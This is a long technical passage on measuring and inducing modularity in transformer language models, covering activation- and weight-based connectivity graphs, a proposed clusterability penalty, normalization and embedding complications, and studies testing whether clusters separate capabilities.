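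### The same nodes, with edges from running the model

*A Path Already Walked* borrows three kinds of connectivity from neuroscience. Structural connectivity would correspond to a model's weights, functional connectivity comes from correlations in activity, and effective connectivity comes from interventions. All three can use heads and MLPs as nodes, but the resulting graphs may differ.

*Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics* (Rocchetti, 2025) builds an effective-connectivity graph of Pythia-14M, which has 24 heads and 6 MLPs. To find the edges from a component, Rocchetti set its output to zero and measured how much every later component's output changed. The edge weight is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the later component's outputs with and without the intervention. The graph keeps only edges where this similarity falls below a threshold.

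Rocchetti repeated this for 143 checkpoints saved during training. The numbers of active nodes and edges grew rapidly over roughly the first 20,000 steps, while the model learned to complete a repeated name, and then began to fall. They fell again between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps. The network seems to form many connections first and then prune them, but all the measurements come from one passage of text. The edges also include indirect effects. If a affects b and b affects c, the graph has an edge from a to c even if c reads nothing that a writes.

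Setting an output to zero can also exaggerate its importance, because later layers may never have received a zero there. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) instead replaces each component's output with the constant that reduces the model's performance least. On the IOI task, the median component's measured effect was 11% as large as with zeros.

Li and Janson also used this method for circuit discovery, which searches for a small set of edges that is sufficient for a task. Each edge in their graph of GPT-2 small joins one component's output to a particular input of another. For each edge, they learned a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the original signal passes through, and they penalized the number of edges kept. When they replaced the signals on removed edges with signals from altered prompts, they found an IOI circuit of 385 edges, about 1% of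 the graph's 32,491.

The replacement signal strongly affected a circuit's measured error. For circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal constants gave an error 62% lower than average values and 88% lower than values from random other prompts. An intervention graph therefore depends on arbitrary choices, as a weight graph does.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each head a separate node at every token position, so a 20-token prompt in GPT-2 small would need 2,880 head nodes. This can show that a head has different functions at different positions, but the size of the graph then depends on the length of the prompt.

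Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to recognize circuits, using 25 model-task pairs with known circuits, and tested it on 16 others. The features of each edge included the signal passing along it for a normal prompt and for an altered one. The median AUROC, which is the probability of ranking a random circuit edge above a random edge outside the circuit, was 0.946. It was 0.926 when edges could not exchange information, so most of the success came from the features of individual edges rather than the structure of the graph.

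A second method, which scored edges from fixed features of the weights, did about as well, with a median of 0.950. Its scoring network still had to learn from the model's outputs on each task, so this result doesn't show that weights alone reveal a circuit. Researchers had also built the test models to contain known circuits, and these models have no normalization layers.

Functional connectivity takes the least computation of the data-based options. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) measured how sharply each head focused its attention in each of 2,000 examples, estimated which heads tended to focus together, and clustered the resulting graph. Xu then switched off a cluster and compared the damage with that from switching off random sets of the same number of heads.

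In OLMo 1B, one cluster consisted of five heads in the first layer. Switching them off raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random heads in that layer. The model was only 1% accurate on this task even with all its heads on, so the result is weak evidence about a working ability. The cluster illustrates a difference between the graphs, because a composition graph has no edges between heads in the same layer and could group these five only through their shared neighbours.

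In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, Xu's clusters matched known head types about three standard deviations better than chance. But switching off the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Clusters of correlated activity therefore also need a causal test.

The most promising compromise uses both weights and activations. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, take the vector that a component actually wrote and pass it through a later component's read weights. If the later component is an MLP, the score is the length of the result. If it is a head, the score is how much the vector makes the attention scores vary between positions, because shifting them all equally does not change the attention pattern. The method needs only one ordinary run of the model.

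Chen and colleagues summed each component's scores over all later heads, or all later MLPs, and then removed the component's signal from their inputs. Within a layer, removing the signal of a component with a higher total generally did more damage, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.96 in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This tests a component's total influence but not each edge separately.

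They also traced individual connections in the IOI circuit. The inhibition heads were among the contributors to the mover heads' queries every time, with a median rank of 1, but among the contributors to the mover heads' keys only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. Merging the three kinds of edge would obscure this difference.

### Why activation-based graphs make awkward penalties

A penalty has to be fast enough to compute throughout training. Rocchetti's method would need 156 extra runs of GPT-2 small for every text, plus gradients through all of them. Li and Janson's replacement constants would need updating whenever the weights changed. Xu's procedure includes a yes-or-no cutoff, which has no useful gradient.

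Training could also make the test miss connections. If two heads write the same signal, setting one to zero may halve a later component's input without changing its direction. The cosine similarity then stays at 1, so the edge disappears even though the later component still depends on the signal. Because the edges depend on the text, a model's clusters might also be separate on the training sample but connected on other text.

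Chen and colleagues' scores can be computed without the repeated runs. With four fixed clusters, we could store the stream as four vectors, each holding what one cluster has written, and compute how much each reader takes from the three clusters other than its own. Reading the stream would then take about four times as much computation. This is a plausible design for a penalty, but it would still depend on the choice of text.

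### Writing a penalty on composition scores

There appears to be no published example of a transformer trained with a penalty on composition scores. Such a penalty is easy to write, however. Assign three heads in every layer to each of four clusters. Let r be one input of a head (its queries, keys or values), and let s(a, r) be the composition score between an earlier head a and that input. The penalty is the average over all inputs of

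Σ s(a, r)² over heads a in other clusters / Σ s(a, r)² over all earlier heads a

This penalty is 0 for a perfect split and about 0.75 for four clusters with no structure. Subtracting the random level would be worse here, because negative scores would then be set to zero and lose their gradient. When computed from the small matrices inside each head, the penalty and its gradients for GPT-2 small take about as much arithmetic as training on 850 extra tokens per step.

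This penalty doesn't require a basis for the residual stream, unlike a penalty on residual coordinates. Heads in the same cluster can use any shared subspace, as long as the other clusters don't read it. We could choose a pretrained model's clusters from its composition graph before fine-tuning.

Dividing by the norms lets a head lower its score with a head in another cluster without changing what that head receives. Suppose the first head writes along one direction and the second reads only that direction, so their score is 1. If the first head also starts writing three times as strongly in a perpendicular direction, the score drops to 1/√10, or 0.32, but the second head still receives the same message. We can fix this by replacing s(a, r) with the norm of the product alone, which takes into account how strongly the first head writes. The reader's norm cancels in the ratio anyway.

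A second loophole remains because the penalty does not depend on the data. Suppose an input receives equal contributions from its own cluster and from another, so the ratio is 0.5. The head in its own cluster, whose original weight is 1, could add a weight of 3 on a stream direction that is always zero. Its squared contribution would rise from 1 to 10 and the ratio would fall to 1/11, but the model would behave the same. Weight decay discourages this, but we should also check a low penalty by removing the connections between clusters.

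We can include the MLPs in the penalty by treating groups of neurons as readers and writers, with W_in and W_out in place of the attention matrices. The sizes of W_OV and W_out are not directly comparable, because a head's W_OV multiplies a stream vector while W_out multiplies neuron activations. Dividing each writer's matrix by the average norm for its type would put heads and neuron groups on a similar scale while still showing which heads write the most.

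## Normalization layers and embedding matrices

So far, we have built the graphs as if later layers read exactly what earlier layers write to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, one of the model's 25 LayerNorms always comes in between. We can fold its linear steps into the neighbouring weight matrices, but its division by the standard deviation links all the clusters, even if the graph shows no edges between them.

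### Folding gains and mean subtraction into the weights

For a stream vector x with 768 coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ Mx / RMS(Mx) + β, where M = I − J/768

J is a matrix of ones, so M subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each of them. RMS is the root mean square, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and γ and β are the learned gains and offsets. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm without changing their output. For a weight graph, the steps are:

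1. Multiply each column of a read matrix by the gain of the coordinate it reads, so that W becomes W diag(γ). Add Wβ to the layer's bias.
2. Subtract the mean from everything that enters the stream. Each write matrix W becomes MW, and the output biases, token vectors and position vectors lose their means too.
3. Compute the edge weights from the new matrices.

The second step works because the stream is a sum of vectors with mean zero, so it also has mean zero. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) makes the same exact replacement wherever a LayerNorm directly follows a linear layer.

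Gains can change a score substantially. Suppose a neuron reads one coordinate from its own cluster and one from another, both with a stored weight of 1, and the coordinates' gains are 0.1 and 1 respectively. C is 0.5 with the stored weights but 0.01 after folding the gains into them, because nearly all of the neuron's input then comes from the other cluster. Zhang's graphs of MLP blocks use the absolute stored weights, so their n-cuts depend on how training divided each coordinate's scale between the gain and the read weights.

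In an attention head, the normalization gain multiplies W_QK on both sides but W_OV only on the input side. The offset β adds W_Qβ to the query bias, so it also changes the edges from the constant node to the keys.

Mean subtraction creates new edges between clusters. If a neuron writes to a single coordinate with weight 1, subtracting the mean gives it a weight of −1/768 to each of the other 767. These edges are real, since LayerNorm lowers every other coordinate slightly when one goes up. But with four equal clusters, 37.5% of the neuron's write weight goes to other clusters if edge weights are absolute values, compared with only 0.1% if they are squared. The difference is smaller for a neuron that writes to its whole cluster with mixed signs, but squared weights are still the safer choice for LayerNorm models.

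Wolanowsky and colleagues give each normalization layer one node for its gains, rather than folding them, and one for its offsets. They connect both nodes to every coordinate. GPT-2 small would have 50 of these nodes, and each would be a hub in a graph built for clustering.

Since the normalization gains change during training, computing a penalty requires folding them in again at every step. A model trained from scratch can omit them. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) moves them into the next layer's weights before training and notes that this is equivalent to removing them. The drawback is that explicit gains help tie the residual stream to the axes in which it is stored.

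### The divisor that all clusters share

Hod and colleagues could fold all of batch normalization into the weights because its divisor is constant after training, but the divisor in LayerNorm and RMSNorm depends on the whole residual stream vector.

If an RMSNorm model's residual stream has two coordinates, one in each cluster, and both equal 1, the RMS is √((1 + 1)/2) = 1 and the next layer receives both as 1. Switching off the second coordinate lowers the RMS to √(1/2), or 0.71, so the next layer receives the first coordinate as 1.41. This is a 41% increase, although no edge joins the clusters.

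If four clusters of coordinates are equally strong, switching one off makes normalization scale the other three up by 15%, and switching three off doubles the fourth. Running one cluster alone therefore tests it at a signal strength it rarely has in the full model.

A cluster can also weaken the others through RMSNorm. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying the whole input by a constant leaves RMSNorm's output unchanged, because the RMS grows by the same factor. But if only one of the four clusters becomes ten times as strong, the RMS rises about fivefold, and the other three reach the next layer at about a fifth of their former size.

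Adding edges to the graph can't capture how normalization links coordinates. If y is the normalized vector, a small change in input coordinate j affects output coordinate i about yᵢyⱼ/768 times as much as the same change in input coordinate i. For two typical coordinates with values near 1, that is about 0.1%. But the effect links every pair of coordinates, depends on the current token, and adds up when a cluster of 192 coordinates changes at once.

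Some neurons seem to act mainly by changing LayerNorm's divisor. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large weights, but they shift the scores of all tokens about equally, and the softmax cancels an equal shift. Yet the model's loss rose when the researchers replaced the neurons' activations with their averages. Such neurons can make the stream vector longer, which increases the divisor, shrinks the differences between the final scores and makes the model less confident. In a version of the model without LayerNorm, the same replacement had no effect.

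The divisor matters for ordinary attention heads too. Baroni and colleagues removed each head's output from the final stream of GPT-2 small and measured the change in the correct token's score. They compared this with the change when the last LayerNorm kept its original divisor. The two changes differed by 49% of the average size of the effect, so a graph that treats the divisor as fixed can give a badly wrong estimate of what removing a component does.

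### Fixing or clamping the divisor

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reports that the divisor does not vary much between texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. The simplest approximation is to divide the read weights by each layer's average divisor. This does not change the C of a single matrix, but it matters in a graph of the whole model, because otherwise layers that read a larger stream would appear to receive too much from it. The average depends on a sample of text, but the graph needs only one number per LayerNorm.

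We can also make the approximation exact by changing the model. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing all of GPT-2's divisors with constants at once damaged the model irreparably, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between. After 300 steps, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.08 on web text, compared with 3.01 for a copy fine-tuned for just as long with its LayerNorms in place. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

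These models are public and convenient for building graphs, but they are overconfident. The largest, GPT-2 XL, had a mean loss of 130 on one dataset because of a handful of texts, although its median loss was close to the original model's.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removes all of GPT-2's internal LayerNorms at the same time and keeps only the final one, with losses in the same range. This is probably enough for a modular model. The final LayerNorm's divisor still connects the clusters, but only at the output, where the softmax connects them anyway.

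To test an unmodified model, we can limit the divisor while parts of it are off. Zhang did this when searching for small circuits in a vision transformer, with every node outside the circuit held at its average value. Each LayerNorm divides by

max(s_full, s)

where s is the divisor it would normally use and s_full is its divisor in the full model on the same input. In the two-coordinate example, s falls to 0.71 but s_full is 1, so the first coordinate stays at 1.

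Zhang clamped the divisor to stop circuits from using LayerNorm to amplify the few nodes they kept. Circuits from the unpruned model relied on this amplification when trained without the clamp, and they lost 22.6 percentage points of accuracy when they had to use the full model's divisors, s_full. But training with exactly s_full was unstable, because the average values sometimes made a token's variance far larger than in the full model, and dividing by the smaller s_full then caused an overflow. The clamp prevents amplification but still lets the divisor grow.

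A clamped circuit can't run by itself because it needs the full model's divisors. The clamp also hides dependence that works through the divisor. If one cluster's main function is to make the others less confident, switching it off under the clamp will seem harmless, but deleting it from the real model will not. The test is therefore worth running both with and without the clamp.

If the remaining clusters have to work as a separate model, we could keep one coordinate that no layer reads and set it to a constant that holds the divisor near its usual size. In the example, this means fixing the second coordinate at 1 and deleting its read weights.

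### Normalizing each cluster separately

Another solution is to divide each cluster's coordinates by that cluster's own RMS. Switching off one cluster then doesn't change the divisors of the others. If each cluster also subtracts its own mean, M becomes block-diagonal, and folding it in no longer creates edges between clusters.

Normalizing each cluster separately changes the architecture, so a pretrained model would need retraining. It also discards information about how strong each cluster is. With one coordinate per cluster, every nonzero coordinate would become 1 or −1. With 192 coordinates per cluster, the pattern inside the cluster survives, but normalization scales a cluster with near-zero activations up to full strength, including any noise in it. That could be harmful just before the unembedding, where an irrelevant cluster would affect the prediction as strongly as a relevant one.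 A final normalization shared across clusters would avoid this.

The closest trained examples come from work on efficiency. In *Parallel Track Transformers*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6, 13 and 30 billion parameters, each made of eight narrower transformers, or "tracks", that run in parallel on different GPUs. Every two, four or eight layers, the model adds up the tracks' streams and passes the sum to every track. Between those points, each track is a stack of standard transformer layers, so its normalization presumably depends only on its own stream.

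When the tracks exchanged signals only every eight layers, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 61.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 63.0% for an ordinary model. The 6-billion-parameter model dropped from 56.0% to 36.0%. Wang and colleagues say full isolation typically makes models worse. *PaPaformer* (2025) describes a much smaller language model with two parallel paths of width 128, each using RMSNorm, between layers of width 256.

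These models suggest that separate normalization is compatible with good performance, at least in larger models. They are weaker evidence about separate capabilities, because the tracks share everything they have computed whenever they exchange signals.

### Four ways to treat the token matrix

GPT-2 small's token matrix holds about 31% of the model's parameters. A graph with both embedding and unembedding uses each of the matrix's 38.6 million entries twice, so it has 77.2 million token edges, almost as many as there are weights in all the layers. The matrix's share of the parameters shrinks with scale, because the matrix grows in proportion to the model's width while each layer grows with the square of the width. In GPT-2 XL, the share is about 5%.

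Some tokens, such as "the" and the comma, are useful to almost every capability, and the choice of graph determines how a penalty affects them.

| Choice | Token nodes | Effect on a token that every capability needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the matrix out | 0 | Every cluster can use it freely |
| One node per token, at input and output | 100,514 | It belongs to one cluster, and its links to the others count as cut |
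| The same nodes with weaker edges | 100,514 | The same, but at a lower cost |
| Split only the residual side | 0 | Each cluster has its own part of the token's vector |

Leaving out the embedding and unembedding matrices is less risky than leaving out attention, because they act only at the start and end of the model, but the graph still loses information. When Wolanowsky and colleagues removed both matrices from the input of their metanetworks, all of the metanetworks became worse at identifying what text a small language model had learned from.

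Token nodes have a clear advantage because their meaning doesn't depend on a choice of basis. If the token "def" lands in one cluster and "plaintiff" in another, we learn something about what those clusters do. Wolanowsky and colleagues give every token an input node and an output node, joined by a coupling edge.

Tokens shared between clusters limit the embedding's C. If a token writes equally to four clusters, three quarters of its squared weight crosses a boundary whichever of those clusters we assign it to. If such tokens hold half of the matrix's squared weight, C can't exceed 0.625. A penalty would push the model to make a common token like "the" write to only one cluster, and the other clusters would then have to get it through connections that the penalty also discourages. The model that adds numbers modulo 113 has the same problem with all of its number tokens.

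Giving token edges less weight keeps the matrix from dominating the volume, but the score then depends on an arbitrary factor, as it does with identity edges. Weighting each token by its frequency is less arbitrary and keeps thousands of rare tokens from determining the result, but it also gives more weight to the shared tokens. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, as it roughly is in natural text, GPT-2's 100 most common tokens make up about 45% of the text.

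Splitting the embedding matrix only along its residual dimension avoids assigning tokens to clusters. With four clusters, each gets a 50,257 × 192 slice of the matrix, and every token can write to all four slices. Removing a cluster also deletes its slice. The embedding weights should not count towards the volume, because they are all internal to a cluster by definition. Including them would lower the n-cut of a model with no structure from 3.00 to about 1.57, if its weights are all of similar size.

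This is probably the best choice for a penalty, though the copies take up space. Each cluster has to distinguish the tokens it uses within 192 dimensions instead of 768, which doubles the typical overlap between unrelated token vectors from 0.036 to 0.072. After training, we can still see which tokens have specialized by measuring how much of each token's squared weight lies in each slice.

### Tied embeddings and positions

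When a model ties its input and output embeddings, as GPT-2 does, pushing a token's vector into one cluster affects both uses, even if different capabilities need the token as input and as output.

When the embedding and unembedding share a matrix, folding subtracts the mean from the embedding and multiplies the unembedding by the final LayerNorm's gains, so the two differ. Suppose half of a token's squared weight lies in cluster A and half in B, and the final gains are 3 in A and 1 in B. The token then writes equally to both clusters, but 90% of its squared read weight is in A. A penalty that includes token nodes should compute both versions from the stored matrix and add their gradients. A token's input and output nodes should share a cluster, because training can't move one without the other. Models with separate embedding and unembedding matrices don't have this restriction.

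GPT-2's position matrix is too small to dominate the volume. But giving each position a node would force that position into one cluster, even though position 5, for example, is no more related to law than to arithmetic. Splitting the residual side works better here too, because each cluster gets its own copy of the position signal. The copies may take up little of the residual stream. In the basis that Bushnaq and colleagues found for GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked position, so four copies would use 16 of the 768 dimensions. Models with rotary encoding have no position matrix.

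### The softmax at the output

Even if two clusters have no connections to each other inside the model, their effects combine at the output because the unembedding adds their contributions to each token's score. The final softmax exponentiates the scores, so adding contributions multiplies their effects on the probabilities.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and cluster A gives the correct one a lead of 2 in score, which makes its probability 88%. If cluster B gives the other token a lead of 2, that probability falls to 50%. B leaves A's prediction unchanged only if it adds the same amount to both scores. To be separable, a cluster therefore has to add the same amount to every token's score when the text is unrelated to its capability.

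Because of the final normalization, switching off one component can also change how much another affects the scores. If A and B are equally strong and B adds nothing to either score, switching B off still raises the lead A gives the correct token from 2 to 2.83, and that token's probability from 88% to 94%.

The softmax also links the clusters during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1. Once one cluster has raised the probability to 99%, the others get almost no gradient for learning the same prediction. This may help clusters specialize, but it could also leave several capabilities dependent on whichever cluster learned a shared skill first.

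A penalty on weights can't prevent any of this, because the softmax has no weights. We could add a loss term that keeps a cluster's scores equal across tokens on text outside its domain, but we would have to decide in advance which text belongs to which cluster.

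## Testing whether the clusters separate capabilities

A perfect score means no edge in the graph joins two clusters. What this guarantees about the model depends on which parts the graph covers.

### What a perfect split guarantees

| Graph | Guarantee if the split is perfect | What can still link the clusters |
|---|---|---|
| One weight matrix | Each output uses only inputs from its own cluster | Everything outside the matrix |
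| One MLP block | Each group of neurons reads from one group of coordinates and writes to one group | All the other layers |
| Shared stream, with attention and home clusters for heads | The model is k narrower transformers | Normalization and the final softmax |
| Virtual weights, with attention | No cluster reads what another has written | Normalization and the final softmax |
| Whole heads, without MLPs | No head reads what a head in another cluster has written | MLPs, normalization and the final softmax |

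We can derive the result for the shared stream layer by layer. First fold the normalization gains and the mean subtraction into the weights. Let xᵢ be the part of the stream, at all positions, that lies in cluster i's coordinates. Each cluster's slice of the token matrix sets the starting value of its xᵢ. A head or neuron with home cluster i reads only xᵢ and adds only to xᵢ, so every layer updates the parts separately:

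xᵢ → xᵢ + Fᵢ(xᵢ / r)

Here Fᵢ is the combined output of the cluster's heads or neurons, and r is the normalization divisor at each position. Since no layer mixes the parts, they are still separate when the unembedding reads them. If Uᵢ is cluster i's slice of the unembedding, the token scores are

scores = Σᵢ Uᵢ xᵢ / r

The clusters therefore interact only through the divisors and the softmax that turns the scores into probabilities. With four equal clusters, GPT-2 small would consist of four transformers, each with a width of 192 and 12 layers of three heads and 768 neurons.

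We can check the graph by holding every divisor at its value in the full model and switching off one cluster. The activations in the other three clusters should not change. If they do, the graph left out a connection or the code has a bug.

A score just short of perfect guarantees much less separation than a perfect one, because small leaks between clusters add up. Suppose all 24 MLP matrices have a C of 0.966, the value that Pythia-70m reached with four clusters. If signals are uncorrelated and we ignore the nonlinear function, a signal that passes through three MLPs keeps about 82% of its squared size in its original cluster. After all twelve, it keeps about 50%, compared with 25% under complete mixing.

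In a graph of whole heads, a composition score of zero means that the later head receives nothing directly from the earlier one. If the graph also includes whole MLPs, a perfect split is practically impossible, because an MLP that reads every direction of the stream has an edge from every earlier head. Removing the MLPs makes a perfect split possible, but the graph then omits the connections that pass through them.

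Even four fully independent transformers need not have separate capabilities. Each could learn a weak version of every task, with their scores added together, much as the three modules in Liu and colleagues' modular addition network each computed an answer to the same sums and the network combined them. If the graph separates cleanly into clusters, we can switch off one cluster without disturbing the computation in the others, but we have to run the model to find out which abilities are lost.

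### The price in weights and accuracy

With four equal clusters, only a quarter of each weight matrix can be nonzero. GPT-2 small would keep 21.2 million of the 84.9 million weights in its layers. Each cluster would also have only 192 of the model's 768 dimensions for its features, which are already packed tightly through superposition.

We could restore the layers' original 84.9 million nonzero weights by doubling the width of the stream to 1,536, which would make each cluster 384 wide. But this would also double the token matrix, from 38.6 to 77.2 million weights.

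Kerce and Fox measured part of this performance loss when they gave every head its own block of the value, output and MLP matrices. Validation loss rose by 8%, which is a 22% increase in perplexity. With the MLP matrices left dense, the loss rose by only 3.3%, so splitting the MLPs caused more than half of the increase. The 8% figure is hard to transfer because the query and key matrices stayed dense and the split models had fewer weights. A complete split would probably raise the loss further, but some of the measured increase may come from having fewer weights rather than from isolation.

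The parallel-track models of Wang and colleagues provide a comparison at equal size, and infrequent communication between tracks hurt some skills more than others. The 6-billion-parameter model lost 20 points on the MMLU exam when its tracks exchanged signals only every eight layers, but fewer than 5 points when they did so every four. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, the least frequent exchanges lowered the score only from 57.6% to 57.4%. At 13 billion parameters, MMLU fell only from 58.3% to 57.1%. Even with the least frequent exchanges, the tracks pooled their results four to six times within the model, whereas four isolated clusters would pool theirs only at the output.

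### A cluster that the others can read

Under a strict split, every cluster needs its own copy of shared skills, such as grammar, and of facts that several fields use. If the shared skills take up 10% of GPT-2 small's neurons, four copies take up 40%, leaving 60% for everything else instead of 90%.

We can avoid the copies by adding a common cluster that the specialized clusters read from but never write to, like the grammar cluster in the example of directed cuts. We can then remove any specialized cluster, or run one with the common cluster as a smaller model, without affecting the remaining clusters except through normalization.

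This arrangement allows more nonzero weights. With one common and three specialized clusters of equal size, every matrix is divided into 16 blocks. The write matrices can still have nonzero weights in four blocks, but the read matrices can have them in seven, because each specialized cluster also reads the common coordinates. GPT-2 small would keep 30.5 million weights in its layers, 44% more than under the strict split.

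Those extra reads lower the score C. If all the permitted weights are of similar size, C is only 4/7 (0.57) for the read matrices, even when the model has exactly the intended structure. A penalty should therefore count reads from the common cluster as internal, which raises the chance level for these matrices from 0.25 to 0.44. It also has to fix the size of the common cluster, since otherwise a common cluster containing the whole model would get a perfect score.

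Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built language models with a shared core and removable modules, though without a weight graph. Their method, GRAM, adds a small MLP beside each main MLP for every domain that a developer might want to remove. In their 800-million-parameter model, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Every batch of text from one of these domains updates that domain's module, but only about half of the batches update the rest of the model. On ordinary text, training switches on a random module a fifth of the time, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

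The compute ratio measures how much of a capability a reduced model keeps. A ratio of 0.6 means that the reduced model has the same loss on a kind of text as an ordinary model had after 60% of its training. In a small model trained on children's stories, the ratio was 0.99 for a category whose module was on and 0.61 for one whose module was off. A model that had never seen the second category reached 0.65, so switching off the module removed about as much capability as leaving out the data.

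The shared core seems essential. Roland and colleagues also tried DEMix, an older design with a module for each domain and no core. It did badly when some domains had little text, because each module had to learn basic language from its own domain alone.

GRAM also shows that a model can have separable capabilities without a clean weight graph. Each module reads the whole stream and writes to all of it, and every later layer can read the result. A graph of this model would probably show no split between the modules and the core. Training separates them by making the core independent of every module. The method needs labels to say which domain text belongs to, but only for some of the text. With labels on only half of the data, the removed domains had an average ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained on filtered data. Filtering can remove only labeled text. Roland and colleagues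 caution that capabilities that overlap too much may be impossible to separate by any method.

### More modular weights, but no smaller circuits

Zhang's study of pruning shows the opposite mismatch, modular weights without simpler computation. It compares a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with copies that have 70% or 90% of their weights removed. The modularity gap in the table is how far the n-cut of the MLP graphs falls below that of shuffled copies.

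To compare the computations, Zhang looked for class circuits. A class circuit is a small set of nodes that still reproduces the model's decisions about one class, such as the American alligator, when every other node is set to its average value. The 74,160 nodes were attention heads' queries, keys and values, MLP neurons, and coordinates at several points in each layer. Zhang trimmed every circuit to the same level of agreement with its own model, because a less accurate circuit can always be smaller. A model's shared core is the set of nodes that appear in at least 90% of its class circuits.

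| Model | Accuracy | Modularity gap | Average circuit, share of all nodes | Shared core relative to circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% | 0.177 |
| 70% pruned | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% | 0.184 |
| 90% pruned | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% | 0.197 |

The gap nearly quadrupled after pruning, but the circuits overlapped at least as much and made up a slightly larger share of the model's remaining weights. The pruned circuits contain three to nine times fewer weights than the dense ones, but this doesn't show that they are simpler, because pruning also left fewer weights in the model as a whole.

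As we saw, most of the extra modularity at 70% pruning comes from the choice of which weights to delete. Pruned models also need finetuning to recover their accuracy, so as another control, Zhang finetuned the dense model in the same way without pruning it. Its modularity gap stayed at 0.27, and its circuits grew by 0.24 percentage points. The circuits of the 70% pruned model grew by 0.58 points more than that.

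Zhang also tested the circuits causally by pruning 70% of the weights without finetuning, then restoring the deleted weights that lay inside one class's dense circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the classes' log-probabilities, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. For the alligator class, accuracy fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when its circuit was restored.

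The size difference is less certain at 90% pruning. Replacing nodes with averages degrades pruned models more than the dense model, which could make their circuits larger. When Zhang used activations from other images instead of averages, there was no clear difference in circuit size between the dense and 90% pruned models. However, no setting produced clearly smaller circuits after pruning.

The study is strong evidence against inferring simpler computation from a modular weight graph, but weaker evidence about clusterability penalties. Each of its graphs covers a single MLP block, so they could not have shown whether clusters continue from layer to layer. Pruning also removes weights from an existing computation, and Zhang suggests that training with a penalty could organize the computation differently. The evidence for this is mixed. Both Zhang and Roland et al. cite Golechha et al. as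 finding that clusterability training produced smaller circuits but no more specialization. Zhang also cites toy networks whose built-in modules specialized only when they were almost completely separate.

### Starting from what the parts do

We can also start with a capability, find the parts of a language model that matter for it, and ask which graph could have grouped those parts.

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) compared how active each MLP neuron of Mistral 7B was on general text and on one particular kind of text. They removed the neurons most specific to that kind until the model's next-word accuracy on it fell by about 20%. On average, this required removing 3.4% of the neurons.

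Removing the neurons for code left accuracy on most other text at 93% to 99% of its usual level. The exceptions were other GitHub text (80%) and StackExchange, a site with many programming questions (86%). We would expect this pattern if code had its own cluster. But removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy to 78% of its usual level on those papers and to 44% on the proceedings of the European Parliament. A set of neurons can therefore look specific to one capability if we don't test it on the other kinds of text that depend on it.

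Pochinkov and colleagues also clustered each layer's neurons into 128 equal groups by the similarity of their input weights. The groups matched the text-specific neurons better in the early and late layers than in the middle. The weights therefore carry some information about function, but the amount varies with depth.

The choice of nodes matters a great deal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) searched five language models for the circuits behind six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. One search used attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes, and another used individual MLP neurons. For each example, the searches kept the 10% of nodes with the largest estimated effect on the answer. A task's circuit was the set of nodes kept for at least half of its examples.

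They then switched off each circuit and compared the damage to its own task with the average damage from switching off the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy, so the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. For circuits made of neurons, it was 29.4 points. A second way of estimating effects gave differences of 5.4 points for heads and MLPs and 26.8 points for neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 MLPs.

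This is a serious problem for graphs with whole MLPs as nodes. The tasks all need many of the same MLPs, but each MLP can be in only one cluster. Dividing the MLPs into neurons removes this problem, but different examples of the same task mostly use different neurons. The neurons in a task's circuit covered only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and MLPs. This doesn't rule out clusters of neurons, since two examples could use different neurons from the same cluster. We could check by measuring how much of each example's circuit falls in each cluster.

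The result also depends on the basis. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for double dissociations, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Two functions are doubly dissociated if damage to one part impairs only the first function and damage to another part impairs only the second. In a recurrent network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, they found no double dissociation between two unrelated tasks when they switched off individual units (a score of 0.00). When they rotated the activations and switched off one subspace for each task, the score rose to 0.37.

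For language models, they trained rotations to put grammar and meaning in separate subspaces. They then used each subspace to search for sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning as a given sentence. In the original coordinates, choosing the right subspace raised the success rate of the grammar search by 33% in relative terms, compared with 85% after rotation. For the meaning search, rotation increased this gain from 16% to 67%.

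These results support searching over rotations before concluding that a model has no clusters. They are weaker evidence for language models than for the recurrent network, because the researchers did not switch off the language models' subspaces and measure the damage. A subspace can contain information about grammar that later layers never use. The researchers also fitted the rotation to one layer at a time, but a graph of the shared stream needs a single rotation for all layers.

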